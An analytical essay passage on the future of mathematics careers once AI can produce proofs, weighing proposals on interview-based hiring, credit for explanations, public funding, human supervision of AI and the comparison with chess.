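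More jobs would not keep everyone in the profession. In Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026), an anonymous doctoral student describes deciding to leave academia after finishing the degree. The student says the reason is that the profession is becoming "something I did not sign up for", not job security or AI's superior ability. This student might refuse even a secure post explaining AI proofs.

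Employment among young programmers fell mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Young mathematicians, by contrast, may leave the field before any university has rejected them, partly because of what they hear from older colleagues. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a talk at Berkeley in September by Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for an AI start-up. He told the students they might be graduating into a profession "that might not even exist". The audience was angry and frustrated.

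### Too early for hiring figures

It is too early to tell from appointments whether universities want fewer mathematicians because of AI. Universities usually advertise academic posts in the autumn for the following year, so most people hired after this autumn's proofs will start work in 2027. Doctoral admissions follow a similar calendar. Grants also take time, and we can't tell from current grants what agencies will support next.

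Job advertisements may change sooner. *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026) asked committees in September to list the activities they expect to remain valuable and to give them a lot of weight in the current hiring season. Counting the advertisements that list these activities and give them a lot of weight would show whether departments are acting on the claim about understanding.

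The figures for 2027 will be hard to interpret. Fewer appointments could reflect general budget cuts, so it would help to compare mathematics with other departments at the same universities. Doctoral admissions could also stay level while applications fall, because departments can accept a larger share of applicants.

### Hiring by conversation

Etingof and Gerovitch want hiring committees to rely much more on talks, interviews and long mathematical conversations. Their shorter version for Proofs and Prompts keeps recommendation letters from people who know the candidate well. Committees would look for broad and deep knowledge, good judgment, independent vision and clear communication. A theorem proved with a lot of help from AI would count as much as any other.

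For students, they would add oral examinations to supervised written tests. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests that after a student states a definition, the examiner could ask what fails if one condition is removed. The examiner could also show her a flawed argument and ask her to find and fix the mistake. A student who had merely memorised an AI's proof would struggle with this, at least if she couldn't consult the AI during the examination.

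Interviewing every applicant would take too long. If 400 people applied for a post and three professors spent an hour with each of them, the interviews would take 1,200 hours of professors' time, or 30 working weeks. A committee would instead use papers and letters to choose perhaps 15 people to interview. The interviews would improve the final choice, but an applicant with a long list of AI-generated papers could still take a place on the shortlist from someone who understands more and has published less.

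It would also favour people who are confident, eloquent or attractive, as Koberda and Kontorovich acknowledge. Koberda worries especially about candidates who are not native speakers, and about a few powerful people deciding what counts as good taste. Kontorovich expects departments that let accent influence their hiring to fall in the rankings eventually, but that would not help the candidates they had rejected. Koberda suggests using several independent interviewers and publishing the criteria, which would help somewhat.

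Better interviews help decide who gets a job but don't fund any positions, so Etingof and Gerovitch make a separate case for public funding. They compare mathematicians to a fire department, which a town maintains because it can't train firefighters after a fire has started. Mathematical expertise also takes years to acquire, and nobody knows which kind society will need. This is a reasonable argument for keeping some experts, but it doesn't show how many. A government has nothing comparable to a town's count of fires to help it decide whether it needs 800 research mathematicians or 8,000.

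### Credit for explaining

Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, wants universities to give credit for "motivated explanations" much as they do for new proofs. A proof can begin with a strange definition and justify it only later. A motivated explanation first presents a problem that makes the definition necessary. The author may start with a natural idea that turns out to be wrong, show where it fails, and repair it. The author also explains why the theorem was worth proving.

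Some of the explanations Sanderson has in mind would make sense only to experts, so he does not mean popularisation. To show how little credit such work gets, he cites the *Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a large guide to the subject. Timothy Gowers spent about half his working time on it for roughly five years. Gowers said he probably wouldn't have been offered the job without a Fields Medal, and that the medal also made him feel freer to do something different.

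A committee would judge an explanation by whether the reader can see where each new idea comes from. Sanderson admits that this is subjective and that no program will ever check it the way Lean checks a proof. Universities could pay for the work of explaining from existing salaries by promoting people who do it well. Sanderson acknowledges that a cynic might call the proposal self-serving, though he earns his living outside academia, so he wouldn't gain a post from it.

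Authors could game this system with the same tools they use to generate proofs. An AI can write an account of how someone might have discovered an idea, even if nobody discovered it that way. A committee that counts explanations would soon have the same problem as one that counts papers. It could ask the author to explain the idea in person, but then it would be relying mostly on the conversation rather than the written explanation.

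Borretti (2026), in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, makes a more basic objection. He expects AI to become the better teacher, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants credit for producing the best explanation. Kontorovich's argument for human teachers avoids this problem because he assumes that students will want a person even if the AI explains better. Borretti also doubts that explanations of the newest mathematics will have a human audience, but this seems too strong, since mathematicians are already studying this autumn's proofs.

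### Deciding what mathematics is worth

Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks mathematicians should stop apologising for changing what they value. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), he argues that assigning value is part of their job. Most theorems have no direct practical use, so their importance depends on what people care about. If alchemy suddenly made gold nearly worthless, nobody would accuse the appraisers of unfairly changing their standards.

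The comparison is fair to the appraisers but leaves out the miners, who would lose their income no matter how well the appraisers did their job. Mathematicians can decide which work deserves admiration, but they can't make a university pay for it.

Braverman separates two complaints behind the view that research mathematics is finished, one that society wastes resources on it and the other about its social prestige. He says that outside critics rarely press the first, and that the United States has only about 8,000 academic research mathematicians. If each costs a university $150,000 a year, the total is $1.2 billion, or about $3.50 per American. A country could easily afford that, but the national total is little help to a dean who must choose between a geometer and a nursing lecturer on a university's budget.

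Prestige is much easier to redistribute. Mathematicians already control most of their prizes, journals and invitations to speak, so they could start honouring explanation or good questions immediately, though they might also favour their friends. An unknown researcher with a correct proof could embarrass the experts, because they had to accept it. She would have a harder time convincing them that her taste was better than theirs.

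Braverman also gives people outside mathematics a practical reason to keep funding it. He thinks people can't govern a world of thinking machines if everyone accepts the machines' answers, so industry and government will need many people with mathematical training. His case for funding therefore depends on how useful mathematically trained people are at supervising AI, as well as on what mathematicians value.

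### People at the controls

In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, Carnegie Mellon mathematician Po-Shen Loh (2026) centres his case on human control. He starts from the principle that people should help humanity flourish, and invites every profession to adopt it publicly. He then argues that people shouldn't expect a superior AI to obey them, because no species has ever handed control of its future to a much less capable one. He concludes that people need an expert in charge wherever AI could do serious harm, from banks to drinking water.

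Loh expects this to create far more skilled jobs than there are people to fill them. AI companies would have to slow down until enough experts were available, or accidents would force them to. In mathematics, people committed to humanity would steer the research even if AI did everything better.

A need for supervisors doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay them. A water company might prefer to save the salary and trust the AI, particularly if its competitors do. Borretti predicts that firms which keep people involved in understanding the results will lose to those that don't. The jobs Loh proposes would then depend on laws, insurers or customers requiring them, which would make his proposal a form of occupational closure.

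Such a rule would at least give employers something to test. A regulator could secretly insert errors into an AI's work and record how many the supervisor caught. Without such tests, a company could hire someone to approve whatever the machine produced. Some cinema musicians in St. Louis had similar jobs until their contracts ran out.

The argument also makes a much stronger case for employing some mathematicians than others. A water company needs someone who understands pumps, chemistry and software, and a specialist in infinite groups may have little to offer it. Pure mathematics might train people to notice faulty reasoning, as both Loh and Braverman would hope. But an employer who wanted that skill could test for it directly, and might find it in a physicist or an experienced engineer.

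### Why chess is a poor model

Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, yet people still play for money. Borretti dismisses most hopes for human mathematics but finds the comparison with chess interesting. The 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of $2.5 million. But very few players can live on prizes, and most professionals also coach, write or stream their games.

Even that prize fund would employ only about 17 mathematicians for a year, assuming each costs $150,000. Supporting all 8,000 in the United States would take 480 such funds every year. Mathematicians would need an enormous audience to raise that much, and few people would enjoy watching mathematical research, which can mean thinking about one lemma for six months.

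Chess also has rules that make a contest between humans possible. Players can't consult a computer, officials check for cheating, and every game starts again from the same position. Mathematical research has no such rules, and a theorem stays proved. A competition could still give people fresh problems and ban AI, as school contests do, but it would reward speed more than insight.

Most mathematicians now use AI, so they resemble chess players who team up with a computer more than those who play unaided. Kontorovich recalls tournaments between such teams, each made up of one person and one computer. The tournaments faded once computers became so strong that a team tended to lose when its human overruled the machine. Spectators who enjoy a contest between two people may have little interest in games where both players follow their computers' advice.

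Chess coaches are a more useful comparison. Their pupils pay to get better at the game, and don't mind that a program on their phone plays better than the coach. Mathematicians could earn a living from teaching in the same way if Kontorovich is right about what students want, but coaches aren't paid to spend half the week on research.
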